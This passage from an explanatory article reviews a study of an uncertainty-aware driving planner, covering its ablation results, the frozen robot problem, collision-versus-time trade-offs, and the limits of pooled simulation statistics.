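The new planner did learn more about the other driver. Its average clarity in merges was 0.84, compared with 0.69 for D-MPPI, and most of the information came early in the encounter. In one merge selected as an illustration, it was the only planner to pull in ahead of a cooperative driver, finishing in 5.4 seconds while the others merged behind in 5.8 to 6.4. But across all the runs, the extra knowledge made it at most slightly safer than D-MPPI.

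The planner is also still too slow for a real car. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, but the planner took an average of 0.32 seconds to find a solution for merges and 0.65 seconds at intersections. Wang and colleagues list faster computation as future work.

### Removing one part at a time

The second experiment was an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Wang and colleagues compared the full planner with three simpler versions over 2,880 runs. They varied five things:

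- the standard deviation of the car's uncertainty about the driver, at five levels from 0.3 to 2.0;
- occlusion, at levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6;
- the driver's aggressiveness, at four values from −0.5 (cooperative) to 0.5 (aggressive);
- the share of outcomes that counts as the worst case, 5 or 10 percent;
- the scenario, a merge or an intersection.

These are the results, pooled over all conditions:

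| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time | Final clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s | 0.61 |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s | 0.58 |
| Probes, but margin doesn't adapt | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s | 0.72 |
| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s | 0.85 |

The version that ignores uncertainty treats its best guess about the driver as the truth. It was the fastest but had about six times as many collisions as the full planner. Sunberg and colleagues' best-guess planner failed in a similar way on the simulated freeway.

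The fixed margin was the safest option, but nearly 13 percent of its runs were neither successes nor collisions. In many of these, the car probably never got across. Robotics researchers call this the frozen robot problem, in which a robot stays where it is because every available path seems too risky. With the full planner, about 6 percent of runs were neither successes nor collisions.

The choice between these two versions depends on how much a collision matters compared with travel time. The full planner saved an average of 2.3 seconds per trip, but its collision rate was 0.4 percentage points higher, or one extra collision in 250 trips. Those 250 trips saved less than ten minutes in total, and nobody would accept a collision in exchange for that on a real road. The simulation is deliberately difficult, so its collision rates don't predict real ones, but where safety comes first, the figures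 don't support replacing the fixed margin.

The exact difference in collisions is also uncertain, because chance could account for part of it. If each version completed all 2,880 runs, as the published percentages suggest, the version with the fixed margin had about 14 collisions and the full planner had about 26.

The comparison doesn't show how much probing contributed, because no version of the planner adapts its margin without probing. The third version only probes, with no change to its margin. If a version that only adapted its margin had done as well as the full planner, probing would have been unnecessary. The published measures also leave out the effect on the other driver, so a planner could score well by edging forward and making people brake, as long as nobody crashed.

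### What the pooled figures can't show

The experiment varies both occlusion and uncertainty about the driver, but it is a limited test of how the two combine because occlusion in this simulation only adds noise to the car's measurements. The other vehicle never disappears, and the car can average several readings to improve a noisy estimate. At Turk and Polk, the buildings left the car with no visual readings of the truck until the last moment. A belief shaped like a bell curve around one visible vehicle also can't represent the possibility that another vehicle is hidden behind a building.

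The simulation has no equivalent of scarce training data either, because the researchers wrote the equations for the human driver instead of having the planner learn them from a limited set of recordings. The drivers' aggressiveness stayed between −0.5 and 0.5, while the planner's uncertainty had a standard deviation of up to 2.0, so the planner often planned for a much wider range of drivers than the simulation contained. Sunberg and Kochenderfer had found this mistake less harmful than the opposite one, in which drivers are more extreme than the planner allows for. The researchers left that second mistake largely untested.

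Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated only two vehicles and assumed the driver's character stays stable during an encounter. The fire truck at Turk and Polk passed a queue that an ordinary truck might have had to wait behind, which shows why a third vehicle could matter. A driver who starts out courteous and then loses patience would also be a problem for a planner whose confidence can only grow.

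Finally, averages over all conditions can't show whether two kinds of missing knowledge do more harm together than separately. The collision rates in this invented example have the same average in both simulations:

| Conditions | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, familiar driver | 1% | 0% |
| Poor view, familiar driver | 2% | 1% |
| Clear view, unfamiliar driver | 3% | 1% |
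| Poor view, unfamiliar driver | 4% | 8% |
| Average | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In simulation A, a poor view adds one percentage point whether or not the driver is familiar, so improving the sensors or the driver model helps by the same amount whether or not the other improves. In simulation B, a poor view and an unfamiliar driver are each almost harmless alone but together cause most of the collisions, so solving either problem would remove most of the danger.

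Wang and colleagues could divide their results by condition, but they would need more runs to learn much about collisions. Five levels of uncertainty about the driver and three of occlusion make 15 combinations, with 192 runs in each. At a collision rate of 0.9 percent, each combination would contain only one or two collisions. Reliably distinguishing a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 2,300 runs per condition. To test the problem at Turk and Polk, researchers would also have to hide the second vehicle completely for part of its approach and train the planner's driver model on datasets of different sizes.
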